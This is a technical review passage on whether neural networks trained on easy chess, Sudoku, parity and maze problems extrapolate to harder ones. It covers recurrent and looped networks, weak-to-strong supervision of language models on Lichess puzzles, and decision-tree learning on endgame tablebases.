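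The new design made training on parity far more reliable. The researchers trained 30 networks of each kind with 32 channels, compared with 400 in the 2022 study. Two of the networks with ordinary recall solved more than 90% of 512-bit strings, while 28 of the constrained networks did.

Bear and colleagues trained on the same 600,000 chess puzzles and tested on those ranked 1,000,000 to 1,100,000, averaging over six networks. The constrained networks performed very similarly to those with ordinary recall at both widths tested. Instability is therefore unlikely to cause the accuracy ceiling.

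A network that is guaranteed to settle may still settle on a wrong answer. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from small recurrent networks trained on Sudoku. One version lacked the part of the network that passes information along rows, columns and boxes. This version settled more strongly than any of the others but solved no puzzles.

### Possible causes of the ceiling

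Bear and colleagues say it is unsurprising that their chess networks don't always extrapolate, since they don't reach 100% accuracy even in training. That may explain their own results, but it doesn't explain the 2022 results. The recurrent networks with neither remedy solved 99.98% of their training puzzles, about as high as the figure for strings, but did worse on the harder puzzles than any other recurrent network in the study.

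On strings and mazes, the networks with both remedies solve nearly 100% of unseen problems at the training size, which suggests that they have learned a procedure that works. On chess, they solve more than 99% of the training puzzles but only about 94% of unseen easy ones, so they have evidently memorized some answers. Some of the 6% they miss may be mates in 1 that have correct answers the dataset doesn't list. Still, a network that had learned to calculate short wins reliably should miss few easy puzzles. If the step it has learned is often wrong on these, repeating the step won't solve the hard ones.

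Bear and colleagues also observe that, unlike in the other tasks, difficulty in chess doesn't come from the size of the problem. One reason this could matter is that these networks store a fixed number of values for each position in the input. A 59×59 maze therefore provides about 43 times as much memory as a 9×9 one, while a harder chess puzzle provides no more than an easy one. The network must track more possible moves and replies with the same 512 values on each of the 64 squares.

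Longer runs can still help when the board size is fixed. Viakhirev and colleagues trained networks with 16 iterations on Sudoku grids and tested them on grids with more blank squares. Accuracy on the harder grids rose from 19% at 16 iterations to 34% with more iterations. Most of these grids have several valid solutions and the researchers accepted any of them, so part of the gain reflects skill at finding any legal solution rather than deducing a unique one. They also tested networks on finding which points of a 16-point graph can be reached from one another. They graded these problems by the exact number of search steps required, which is much more like grading chess positions by depth than by rating. The networks solved 92% of problems one level beyond their training, but needed no extra iterations to do so.

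Bear and colleagues' third suggestion is that the structure of the chess data interacts badly with the network's design. They don't develop it, but it seems the most plausible of the three. Unlike a long string, a highly rated puzzle may depend on an idea that rarely appears in easy ones, such as a quiet move like White's rook to a6 in Morphy's problem. A network that has seldom seen such moves can't learn them by running longer. And since ratings track depth only loosely, many highly rated puzzles may need no more steps than the easy ones, and extra iterations would help little with those.

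Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Bear and colleagues report results for a network trained on the harder puzzles, a control that was also missing in 2021. If such a network reached around 94% accuracy on them, the ceiling would come from training only on easy puzzles, not from the network's design or the puzzles themselves.

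## Looped transformers on chess, Sudoku and parity

All the networks in the 2021, 2022 and 2024 chess experiments were convolutional, so the accuracy ceiling could come from that design rather than from recurrence in general. A convolutional layer combines information only from nearby squares, whereas attention lets a single transformer layer combine information from any squares, such as those of a rook on a1 and a king on a8. Labovich trained small looped transformers on chess, Sudoku and parity, and compared them with ordinary feed-forward transformers.

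His looped networks, only some of which have recall, repeat a single transformer layer that keeps 256 numbers per square. He trained them with progressive loss for up to 30 iterations and ran them for 500 at test time.

### When extra iterations are safe

Once a network's state (its full set of intermediate values) reaches a fixed point, the network gives the same answer after 5,000 iterations as after 500. Bear and colleagues built convergence into their convolutional networks, whereas Labovich studied when ordinary training produces it. He proposes three conditions for useful extra iterations:

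- The fixed point attracts nearby states. Rounding errors constantly nudge the values, so a network will almost never reach a fixed point that repels them.
- The fixed point varies with the puzzle. Otherwise the network gives every puzzle the same answer.
- The weights that meet the other two conditions fill a broad region, not a narrow sliver that training would usually miss.

Near a fixed point, each iteration multiplies a small deviation by a matrix J. If the spectral radius of J, its long-run growth factor per iteration, is below 1, the deviation dies out and the fixed point is attracting. The spectral radius was 0.96 in several of Labovich's Sudoku networks. At that rate, a deviation takes about 56 iterations to shrink to a tenth of its size, so a network may need many more than the 30 iterations used in training to settle.

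### Why the loop needs recall

Without recall, the fixed points are the solutions of f(x) = x, where f is one iteration and x is the state. If the state contains N numbers, this gives N equations in N unknowns. For almost any choice of weights, the solutions are isolated, much as two curves on a page usually cross at separate points. There are therefore countably many solutions, and only finitely many if the network keeps its values within bounds. The equations don't include the puzzle, so the puzzle can only influence which fixed point the network reaches.

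For example, suppose a loop starts with a single number x and replaces it with tanh(2x) at each iteration, where tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Every positive starting value ends at about 0.96 and every negative one at about −0.96, so the loop preserves only the sign of its input. With recall, each iteration could instead replace x with 0.5x + p, where p is the input. That loop settles at 2p, so each input has its own fixed point.

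A finite list of end states could be enough for chess. An answer marks two of the 64 squares, so there are only 2,016 possible answers, and the network would need one fixed point for each. The more serious difficulty is learning to choose among them. Without recall, the puzzle enters only through the starting state, so training depends on how that state affects the final one. A fixed point that attracts nearby states makes long runs safe, but it also makes this effect shrink exponentially with the number of iterations, which removes the signal that training needs. With recall, the puzzle influences every iteration, and this influence need not fade.

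Labovich's results fit the argument. His best chess network without recall solved 17% of the harder puzzles, while his best with recall solved 41%. On parity, networks without recall solved up to 95% of 32-bit strings but no 512-bit strings.

### Keeping training stable

Recall makes good fixed points possible, but training is more likely to reach them if the network also controls the size of its values at the end of each iteration. Labovich calls this outer normalization and tested two forms of it. One rescales the values after each update, and the other uses a learned gate to blend the old values with the new.

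The difference is clearest at the highest learning rate he used for chess. All the networks below have recall, and the figures are means and standard deviations over ten training runs.

| How the network controls its values | Easy puzzles | Hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Rescales only the inputs to each update | 0% | 0% |
| Rescales the inputs and outputs of each update, but not the running values | 45.7% ± 39.4 | 23.8% ± 20.5 |
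| Rescales the running values | 73.3% ± 3.5 | 37.0% ± 3.1 |
| Uses a learned gate | 78.3% ± 1.0 | 41.3% ± 1.2 |

The large spread in the second row is consistent with four failed runs and six successful ones. At the lowest learning rate, though, networks like those in the first row solved 70% of easy puzzles and 34% of hard ones, more than networks that rescaled their running values. For chess, then, outer normalization mainly allows faster training. Rescaling alone raised the best hard-puzzle accuracy only from 36.8% to 37.0%. The rest of the improvement came with the gate, which also gives the network about 40% more weights.

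It is less clear whether settling explains which networks do well. Labovich tested each Sudoku network for settling on five puzzles. His best design settled on two of the five and solved 37% of hard puzzles, while another settled on four and solved 2%. Five puzzles are too few for a firm conclusion, and he describes his conditions as necessary rather than sufficient. He also reports no such test for chess, so the link between fixed points and chess accuracy is indirect.

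### Chess and Sudoku side by side

For chess, Labovich trained the network on 40,000 Lichess puzzles rated below 1,600 and measured in-distribution accuracy on 10,000 more from the same range. The hard test set contains 10,000 puzzles rated 1,600 to 2,000. As in the earlier studies, the network has to mark the two squares of the first move.

His Sudoku puzzles come from the Sudoku-Extreme dataset, which grades each puzzle by how often Tdoku, a fast solving program, undoes a guess. He trained on 40,000 puzzles from the easier 80% and tested on the rest, which require Tdoku to undo more than 38 guesses. This scale measures a search program's work, so it is closer to depth than a human rating, although a different solver would give different counts.

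The table shows each type of network at the settings that gave its best accuracy on hard problems. For parity, the easy problems are 32-bit strings and the hard ones are 512-bit strings.

| | Chess, easy | Chess, hard | Sudoku, easy | Sudoku, hard | Parity, easy | Parity, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, with recall | 78.3% | 41.3% | 57.8% | 34.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Looped, no recall | 43.9% | 17.2% | 37.5% | 8.5% | up to 95.0% | 0% |
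| Ordinary, 15 layers | 78.0% | 40.5% | 3.9% | 0.2% | up to 60.3% | omitted |

Labovich left the ordinary networks out of the hard parity test because each of their layers combines only a few neighbouring bits, so 15 layers can't carry information across 512 bits.

On chess, the looped and ordinary networks are practically tied, since the looped network's lead of 0.8 points is about the size of the variation between training runs. Labovich also picked the best settings by their accuracy on the hard puzzles, from 24 combinations for the looped networks with recall and 12 for the ordinary ones. One ordinary design averages 33.7% on hard puzzles, but its standard deviation of 17.8 points is what two complete failures in ten runs would produce. If two runs did fail completely, the other eight averaged about 42%, slightly above the best looped network.

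Looped and ordinary networks that are equally accurate on easy puzzles also perform almost equally on hard ones. At 75.0% accuracy on easy puzzles, a looped network solves 38.4% of hard puzzles and an ordinary network solves 37.5%.

The looped network gets this result with 1.4 million weights, compared with 12 to 18 million, but it needs much more computation. At 500 iterations it applies 33 times as many layers as the ordinary network.

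The gap between looped and ordinary networks is larger on Sudoku than on chess, but it is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it seems. The ordinary networks solved at most 3.9% of unseen easy puzzles, so they had little skill to carry over to hard ones. The loop mainly helped by making the easy puzzles learnable. The looped network's fall from 58% on easy puzzles to 35% on hard ones is more relevant, and it is not much smaller, proportionally, than the fall on chess.

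Looped networks can score much higher on Sudoku. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 55.0% on Sudoku-Extreme for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recurrent network whose developers introduced Sudoku-Extreme. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 98.41% on Sudoku for a recurrent network with 13.6 million weights, and finds that extra computation at test time helps in only some domains. But Labovich points out that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's tests used problems like those in training and no extra iterations, so they don't measure extrapolation.

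Labovich's chess networks still work after running for more than sixteen times as long as in training, which is an improvement on the networks of 2021. But he reports accuracy only at 500 iterations, so it is unclear whether the last 470 solved any additional puzzles. Like the earlier studies, his lacks a network trained on the harder puzzles for comparison.

### Where the recurrent advantage went

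In a 2022 experiment, recurrent networks led feed-forward ones by 21.5 percentage points on harder chess puzzles and by 11 on easy ones. In Labovich's experiment, the leads were 0.8 and 0.3 percentage points. The two experiments differ in architecture, in the amount of training data and in how they split the puzzles.

Architecture is the most likely explanation. The feed-forward networks of 2022 were already far behind on easy puzzles, so part of the gap reflected how poorly deep convolutional networks with separate weights learn chess. To detect that a rook attacks along a file, such a network has to pass information from square to square, and each block must learn to do this separately, whereas a recurrent network learns it only once. Attention makes most of this unnecessary, so the ordinary transformer is at less of a disadvantage.

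Labovich trained on 40,000 puzzles, one-fifteenth of the 600,000 used in 2022. If weight sharing helped in 2022 by preventing memorization, it should have helped more with the smaller dataset, but its lead disappeared. The smaller dataset could still be hiding a difference. Both of Labovich's designs solve only 78% of easy puzzles, compared with 94% for the 2022 recurrent networks, and repeating an unreliable step is unlikely to help much.

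The split explains the lower scores better than it explains the tie. The 2022 test puzzles came from just above the training cutoff, whereas Labovich's cover a 400-point range, which should lower accuracy for both designs. His higher cutoff might even have helped the looped networks, since very easy training problems can encourage shortcuts. Bear and colleagues found that their constrained networks, when trained on 9×9 mazes, often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so they trained on 17×17 mazes instead.

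Training ordinary transformers on the 600,000 puzzles from 2022 would separate the effect of architecture from that of data. Labovich's explanation is that chess is the least naturally iterative of his three tasks. That may be true of picking the first move in a puzzle, which often takes only pattern recognition, but it is less convincing for chess in general, because the definition of a forced mate repeats the same step at every depth.

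### Criteria for useful extra iterations

A tie in accuracy can't show what a network does with its iterations. In August 2026, Viakhirev and colleagues proposed four behavioural criteria for judging this, and said that a network should meet all of them:

- On problems harder than any in training, accuracy rises when the network runs for longer than it did in training.
- The answer stops changing later on harder problems, and the final answer is correct.
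- The correct answer climbs gradually in the network's internal ranking of candidates. If it is already on top after the first iteration, later iterations are only polishing a guess.
- Once the network has found its answer, further iterations don't change or damage it.

They tested these criteria on Sudoku, graph search and addition, among other tasks, but not on any two-player game.

When the researchers removed the extra injection of the puzzle before each update, their Sudoku network learned to leave its state unchanged and stopped after two iterations on every puzzle. Other designs solved nearly all the easy puzzles but kept moving through new states, and extra iterations did not improve their results on harder ones. A network could also drift steadily away from good answers or settle firmly on wrong ones.

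A training penalty on the size of the final update counteracted drift by encouraging the network to make its answer a fixed point. Without the penalty, accuracy on harder Sudoku puzzles fell from 34% to 3%. Penalizing changes in the visible answer alone did not work, because the hidden state kept changing.

Viakhirev and colleagues also give an exact condition for when it is safe to continue. Let z_t be the state after t iterations, and let R_t be the total distance the state will still travel:

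R_t = ‖z_{t+1} − z_t‖ + ‖z_{t+2} − z_{t+1}‖ + …

If R_t is smaller than the distance from z_t to the nearest state that gives a different answer, the answer can never change. In the experiments, none of the 17 competent networks that settled lost more than 0.4 percentage points from running longer. Among those that drifted, 22% lost more than ten points.

Larger models can have the same problem. In Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, none of the 2,585 internal trajectories measured settled. On a small addition task, its accuracy was 69% after 8 iterations and zero from 32 onwards.

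### Depth without extra iterations

The addition experiments come closest to grading by exact depth. All the numbers have 32 bits, and difficulty is the length of the longest carry, which is the number of consecutive columns a 1 has to pass through. Viakhirev and colleagues trained networks on carries of length 2 and 4 with 16 iterations. One looped design with attention then solved about 80% of problems with carries of length 8, and more iterations added only about two percentage points. On carries of length 16, its answer stopped changing after about 15 iterations, so the number of iterations it used closely tracked the number of steps in the problem.

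This is good evidence of extrapolation in depth, even though the network needed almost no extra iterations. Short carries don't use up 16 iterations, so the network had room for longer calculations within the training limit. The same could happen in chess. If a network worked out one ply per iteration, 30 iterations would cover a mate in 15, which is far longer than a typical Lichess puzzle. A flat accuracy curve after 30 iterations therefore doesn't rule out calculation. A more informative test would be whether the network settles on its answer later for a mate in 4 than for a mate in 2, which requires puzzles labelled by depth.

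Going beyond the training limit was much harder. The researchers trained 25 networks with only 8 iterations and tested them on longer carries with more iterations. Average accuracy was 59% on carries of length 8, 6% on length 16 and 2% on length 28. Only one network solved more than half of the length-16 problems. In an earlier set of five runs, one network had solved 88% of them, but this did not recur in the larger set.

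### Looped networks in other games

*Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Palma, Santos and Dias, 2025) combined the 2022 recall design with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searching ahead. The network was trained on small maps, then tested on larger ones with more iterations. Unlike mazes and Sudoku, these games have two players, but their difficulty comes from map size rather than the length of a forced win. A gain on larger maps could simply mean that the network applies the same local tactics in more places.

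*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) avoids the uncertainties of training by setting network weights by hand, directly from the rules of ten games of increasing difficulty. The method broke down at the level of chess endgames, and a second game at that level showed that the severity of the failure varied with the length of the plan required. The paper attributes the limit to the networks' lack of recursion and proposes building a looped network by hand to test whether the limit changes.

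## Language models taught chess puzzles by weaker models

Every recurrent and feed-forward chess network described so far learned from puzzles alone. A language model starts with an advantage because it is first trained to predict huge amounts of text, which may include whole chess games. This stage is called pretraining. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) further trained pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on Lichess puzzles. In their main experiment, weaker models supplied the labels, which were often wrong. An appendix describes an easy-to-hard experiment, in which they used correct labels but only for easy puzzles.

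### Weak supervisor, strong student

Burns and colleagues simulated a problem that people may face with future AI systems. If a system becomes better than people at a task, the people training it will sometimes label its good answers as bad and its bad answers as good. The researchers used a small model in place of the people and a larger model in place of the future system. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the larger model learns from the smaller one's labels and still outperforms it.

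The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. (Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task.) This model is the weak supervisor, and its answers to a fresh set of problems are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the larger model can do.

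The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three accuracies:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor solves 40% of the test problems, the ceiling model solves 70% and the student solves 52%. The student has recovered 12 of the 30 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 40%. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

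With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes, so it isn't obvious that the PGR should ever be above zero. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining has already given the larger model most of the ability it needs, and the labels only have to indicate which task to perform, which they call elicitation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers a related explanation, that supervisor and student have complementary knowledge. It gives the example of a supervisor at 70% and a student that improves from 60% to 75%, which is possible if the two make different mistakes. Its experiments cover 15 of the language tasks from 2023 but not chess.

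### The chess setting

The puzzles come from the 2021 dataset used for the recurrent networks. Each prompt gives the language model only the moves of the game in standard notation, from the first move to the puzzle position. The model has to work out from this list where the pieces stand and produce the next move. In one sample puzzle, rated 2,253, the prompt lists 41 moves by each side and the correct answer is White's 42nd.

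Burns and colleagues used 50,000 puzzles to train the weak supervisors, another 50,000 for the supervisors to label, and 5,000 for evaluation. The weak label is the move to which the supervisor assigns the highest probability. As with the recurrent networks, only the first move of the solution counts.

The puzzles were drawn at random, not sorted by difficulty, so the student trains and is tested on the same mixture of easy and hard puzzles. The main experiment measures how well a student learns despite wrong labels, and a high score would not be evidence of easy-to-hard generalization.

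### What happened as the models grew

The largest model used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On chess, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. On the language tasks it rose, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.

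Some of the fall in PGR on chess comes from how PGR is calculated. In the example above, if a larger student still scored 52% but the ceiling rose to 80%, PGR would drop from 40% to 30%, although the student solved just as many puzzles. With the smallest supervisors, accuracy does look flat as the students get larger. The larger students had more to gain from pretraining, but they showed little of that gain when trained on these labels.

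PGR also doesn't account for how well the student performed before fine-tuning. The GPT-4 family can attempt the puzzles zero-shot, meaning without training on puzzles, because its pretraining data contained games in the same notation. Zero-shot accuracy improves with model size, and Burns and colleagues found that some students trained by much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than they had zero-shot. Such a student can still have a positive PGR. If the student at 52% had started at 55%, its PGR would be 40% even though training had made it worse.

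### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

Because PGR was high for small gaps in size and low for large ones, Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in several small steps. In bootstrapping, as this is called, the weakest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a still larger one. They used two intermediate sizes before the final student, with a new set of 50,000 puzzles at each step.

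An idealized example shows how much a chain of intermediate models could help. Suppose four models of increasing size would solve 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the puzzles after training on correct labels. If the largest learns directly from the smallest with a PGR of 5%, it reaches 41.5%. If each model instead learns from the next smaller one with a PGR of 40%, the second reaches 44%, the third 50.4% and the largest 58.2%, which recovers 61% of the original gap. The extra accuracy comes from the intermediate models, which use some of the ability they gained in pretraining to produce better labels than those they were trained on.

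On the chess puzzles, bootstrapping improved PGR, especially for the larger students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off when students learned directly from a much weaker supervisor. Preliminary tests showed only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer. This makes sense, because in those two settings PGR didn't fall as the size gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less reason to split the gap into steps.

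The chain moves from small models to large ones, with puzzles of every difficulty at each step. A different experiment could increase the puzzle depth at each step. A network trained on mates in 1 and 2 might label mates in 3, train on its own labels, and then attempt mates in 4. Errors could accumulate, but the experimenter could measure them at every step because the exact depths are known.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

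Weak supervision gives a student some wrong labels, whereas easy-only supervision gives it correct labels but no hard puzzles. A weak model labels puzzles of every difficulty and makes mistakes throughout the range, though presumably more on the hard ones. If it labels 90% of easy puzzles and 30% of hard ones correctly, its student still trains on hard positions, some of them with the right move. The student may learn from those correct labels if the wrong moves follow no pattern.

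Wrong labels do more harm when the student can easily imitate them. Burns and colleagues showed this on a set of science questions. A simplified student that could reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly did hardly better than the supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisor, the student did much better than its labels. In another test, on language tasks, they added the supervisor's answer to every question so the student could copy it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

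A weak supervisor is probably most reliable on easy puzzles, so discarding its doubtful labels might leave a smaller, cleaner training set. Burns and colleagues tested this by training only on the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. On both the language tasks and chess, this helped only when the weak labels were very bad, for example 60% correct, and stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% correct. Discarding labels removes errors, but it probably also narrows the range of puzzles the student learns from.

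### Correct labels below a rating cutoff

In the appendix, Burns and colleagues used only correct labels. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1,300 in steps of 100. Each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except that only 25,000 were available below 800. They tested the models on puzzles of all ratings and separately on hard ones, rated above 2,000. They also trained models on all puzzles and on hard puzzles alone. The recurrent-network studies lack the control of training on hard problems alone.

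They plot the accuracies without printing them, so their description of the results has to serve:

- On test puzzles of all ratings, the models trained on easy puzzles performed well and beat their zero-shot accuracy, even with a cutoff of 800.
- On puzzles above 2,000, they did about as well as zero-shot or slightly worse.
- With cutoffs of 900 and 1,200, the improvement over zero-shot extended beyond the training range, often to a rating of 1,500 or higher.

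By the Elo formula, a person rated 1,200 would solve about 15% of puzzles rated 1,500 and 1% of those rated 2,000. Gains at 1,500 from a cutoff of 1,200 are therefore a substantial step on the human scale. They are good evidence of easy-to-hard generalization over a limited range of ratings.

The models may have improved without learning to calculate further. The games used in pretraining record the moves that people played, which are often quiet or mistaken, whereas a puzzle's solution is the best move. Training on even very easy puzzles might therefore lead a model to predict a decisive move where it would otherwise have predicted a typical human one. That would help mainly in positions whose tactic the model could already recognize, which fits the finding that the benefit disappears on the hardest puzzles. Results by solution length would help test this explanation, but the appendix divides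 the puzzles only by rating.

Burns and colleagues point out that puzzles easy for people can be hard for models. A rating cutoff of 2,000 also doesn't divide puzzles by depth, though it can appear to in a small dataset. In the 1,118 puzzles of *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, all those with one- and two-move solutions are rated below 2,000, and all those with three to five moves are rated above it. If a model's accuracy dropped at 2,000 on that set, nobody could tell whether solution length or rating was responsible.

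The language tasks had no human difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues graded each problem by the smallest model that could consistently solve it. They then trained models on problems up to a chosen difficulty, keeping the number of problems fixed. Even with every label correct, leaving out harder problems generally lowered accuracy, though large models trained on easy problems often still performed well. The same method would work for grading chess puzzles without relying on human opinion of difficulty, but it would not measure depth.

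### What the models had already seen

To show extrapolation in depth, an experimenter has to keep deep positions out of all training, including pretraining. The GPT-4 family's pretraining data contained complete games between players rated 1,800 or higher. A game that ends in checkmate passes through a mate in 1 and sometimes a mate in 4 or 5, and the record lists the moves that followed. These moves are unreliable labels because players often miss the fastest win, but they exist at every depth. A depth cutoff in fine-tuning doesn't remove them from the pretraining data. If a fine-tuned model solves a deep puzzle, the fine-tuning may only have elicited an ability the model already had.

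A model may have seen some of the exact puzzle positions during pretraining, along with the moves that came next. Each prompt repeats the moves of the Lichess game that its puzzle came from, and the description of the chess data doesn't mention removing these games from pretraining. The overlap is probably limited, because the pretraining data left out games by weaker players, and the players didn't always play the winning move.

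Burns and colleagues aim to elicit abilities, so they raise a narrower objection, which they call pretraining leakage. Their models were pretrained on many examples of human-level performance, but nobody can supply a future system with examples of performance beyond human level. Abilities that are not demonstrated in the pretraining data may be harder to elicit, so Burns and colleagues accept that their results could be "overly optimistic".

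In an experiment with images, AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled pictures for a student built on DINO, a network that had learned from pictures without any labels. The student reached 64.2%, recovering 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the student's ceiling of 74.9% (its performance gap recovered, or PGR). Weak labels can therefore elicit an ability even if pretraining never included labelled examples of the task. The result is encouraging for weak-to-strong generalization, but classifying a picture doesn't require the student to carry a calculation further than before.

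The lack of improvement on puzzles rated above 2,000 is easier to interpret than the gains on lower-rated ones. The models had been trained on whole games and could already solve some hard puzzles, but fine-tuning on easy puzzles did not help them solve more. If they had learned a repeatable step from the easy puzzles, they should have improved at least somewhat on the hard ones, unless those are hard for reasons other than depth.

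Small models trained only on chess would make pretraining data easier to check. *Easy2Hard-Bench* used one trained on a million Lichess games, which were kept separate from the benchmark's puzzles. The models in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also learned from Lichess games before training on puzzles rated above 2,000, in the format Burns and colleagues introduced. Neither experiment removed deep positions from the games, but a researcher with a known collection of games could count or remove them.

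### Later experiments on chess

In *Explanation, Debate, Align*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024) report using GPT-4-family models on Lichess data and describe the same pattern, with high PGR for small gaps in model size and lower PGR for large ones. This is weak evidence of replication because their chess findings largely restate the 2023 findings and they give chess accuracies only in a graph.

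*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) is a more useful successor. The researchers used two families of openly available language models, OLMo2 and Qwen3, and tried to identify which weak labels are correct. A small extra network, the trust function, uses the supervisor's internal values at the end of the supervisor's answer to estimate the probability that the move is right. It learns to do this from a separate set of puzzles with known answers. The researchers then trained students on the labels with the highest estimates.

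The table shows the results for OLMo2. The supervisor has one billion weights (1B) and solves 28.5% of the test puzzles. The last two columns give PGR values calculated from the published accuracies.

| Student | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels | PGR, random | PGR, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 34.7% | 37.4% | 37.7% | 67% | 97% |
| 7B | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 35% | 52% |
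| 13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 38% | 50% |

Without filtering, the two larger students recover a little over a third of the gap, compared with two-thirds for a student the same size as its supervisor. This broadly matches the 2023 results. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report higher figures, such as 70% for the 7B student, because they measure "recovery" from the untrained model's accuracy instead of the supervisor's.

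Before training, every model scored zero under the test conditions, so there is no useful zero-shot baseline. A Qwen3 model with four billion weights reached only 4% accuracy after training on 5,000 correctly labelled puzzles, and 28% with 10,000. Some of this early training may just have taught the model to answer in the required form, so the zero scores are poor evidence that the models had learned no chess in pretraining.

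The Qwen3 results look better still, but they are harder to trust. The smallest model is listed as solving only 6.9% of puzzles, yet the 14B student solved 38.1% after training on that model's labels for a random set. With correct labels, the same student solved only 39.9%. It seems unlikely that labels that were 93% wrong could work almost as well. The trust function's reported error also suggests that the supervisor was right more than 6.9% of the time on the puzzles used to check it. A PGR based on the 6.9% figure would probably be misleading.

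Comparisons between Qwen3 students don't depend on the supervisor's listed accuracy, and they help separate the effect of wrong labels from that of a narrower range of puzzles. The filter favoured lower-rated puzzles, so it made the training set easier as well as more accurately labelled. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore also trained students on randomly chosen puzzles with the same mix of ratings as the filtered set, and on the filtered puzzles with correct labels.

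| Training puzzles and labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Easier puzzles, weak labels | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Filtered puzzles, weak labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered puzzles, correct labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Random puzzles, correct labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

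Easier puzzles alone helped the two smaller students and slightly hurt the two larger ones. The last two rows are closer to an easy-to-hard comparison, because all their labels are correct and only the choice of puzzles differs. Training on the filtered puzzles, which tend to be easier, lowered two students' accuracy by about a point and raised the largest student's by nearly four. However, the filter has no rating cutoff. The accuracies also cover all the test puzzles together, so the largest student might have improved only on easy ones.

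Replacing the filtered weak labels with the dataset's answers slightly lowered accuracy for all four students. This changed fewer than 5% of the labels, and about two-thirds of the moves that the dataset counts as wrong apparently lead to checkmate. Some of the "wrong" labels were therefore good moves that the dataset doesn't list, a problem that also affects the scoring of mates in 1.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also repeated the bootstrapping experiment, starting with the smallest Qwen3 model and ending with the 14B one. Without filtering, the chain raised the largest student's accuracy only from 38.1% to 39.1%. With filtering at each step, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 48.2%, above the 40% that the same model reached on correct labels for random puzzles. The "ceiling" in PGR therefore depends on which puzzles the experimenter chooses for training, and a student can exceed it.

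## Networks trained on endgame tablebases

Endgame tablebases avoid two problems that complicate the language-model experiments, wrong labels and unknown pretraining data. Every label in a tablebase is exact, and a network that starts from random weights has learned only from its training positions. Researchers have trained programs on solved endings since the early 1980s, but most of them studied how compactly a program could describe a table rather than whether it could generalize beyond the depths it was trained on.

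### Decision trees for short losses

Quinlan (1983), in *Chess (King-Rook vs. King-Knight)*, described positions with White's king and rook against Black's king and knight using yes-or-no attributes, such as whether Black's king can move next to its knight. His program, ID3, turned such examples into a decision tree, a series of questions about the attributes that ends in a verdict. It produced correct and very fast rules for positions lost within two ply and for those lost within three.

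A person chose the attributes, and they already contained part of the solution. Whether Black's king can move next to its knight, for example, is a fact about what could happen one ply ahead. Such attributes may be enough to identify a loss two or three ply away, but there is little reason to expect them to identify one ten ply away. Someone would probably have to invent new attributes for the longer losses, so there is no sign in the trees of a step that a program could repeat to find them.

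### King and rook against king, one depth at a time

The next well-known test used a simpler ending and gave the learner less help. According to *Learning rules from chess databases*, Muggleton, Bain and two colleagues proposed the original task in 1989. The program had to recognise illegal positions with a white king, a white rook and a black king, which doesn't involve depth. Learning programs that did well on real-world tasks had still failed on relatively simple chess problems.

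Bain then studied depth, using the king-and-rook table of 28,056 positions, all with Black to move. Bain and van Hoff (1994) count the positions at each depth in *Chess Endgame Database for White King and Rook against Black King (KRK)*.

| Moves White needs | Positions | Moves White needs | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (checkmate) | 27 | 9 | 1,712 |
| 1 | 78 | 10 | 1,985 |
| 2 | 246 | 11 | 2,854 |
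| 3 | 81 | 12 | 3,597 |
| 4 | 198 | 13 | 4,194 |
| 5 | 471 | 14 | 4,553 |
| 6 | 592 | 15 | 2,166 |
| 7 | 683 | 16 | 390 |
| 8 | 1,433 | draw | 2,796 |

Short wins are scarce here, unlike on Lichess. Only 351 of the 25,260 wins need two moves or fewer, so a network trained only on the shortest wins would have very few examples.

The learner received the coordinates of the three pieces, plus the row and column differences between them. With these inputs, two short rules can describe all 27 checkmates at depth zero, not counting mirrored and rotated copies. In every checkmate, Black's king is on an edge and the rook attacks it along that edge from at least two squares away. In 21 of them, White's king stands directly opposite Black's king, two squares away. In the other six, Black's king is in a corner and White's king is one step to the side of the square directly opposite.

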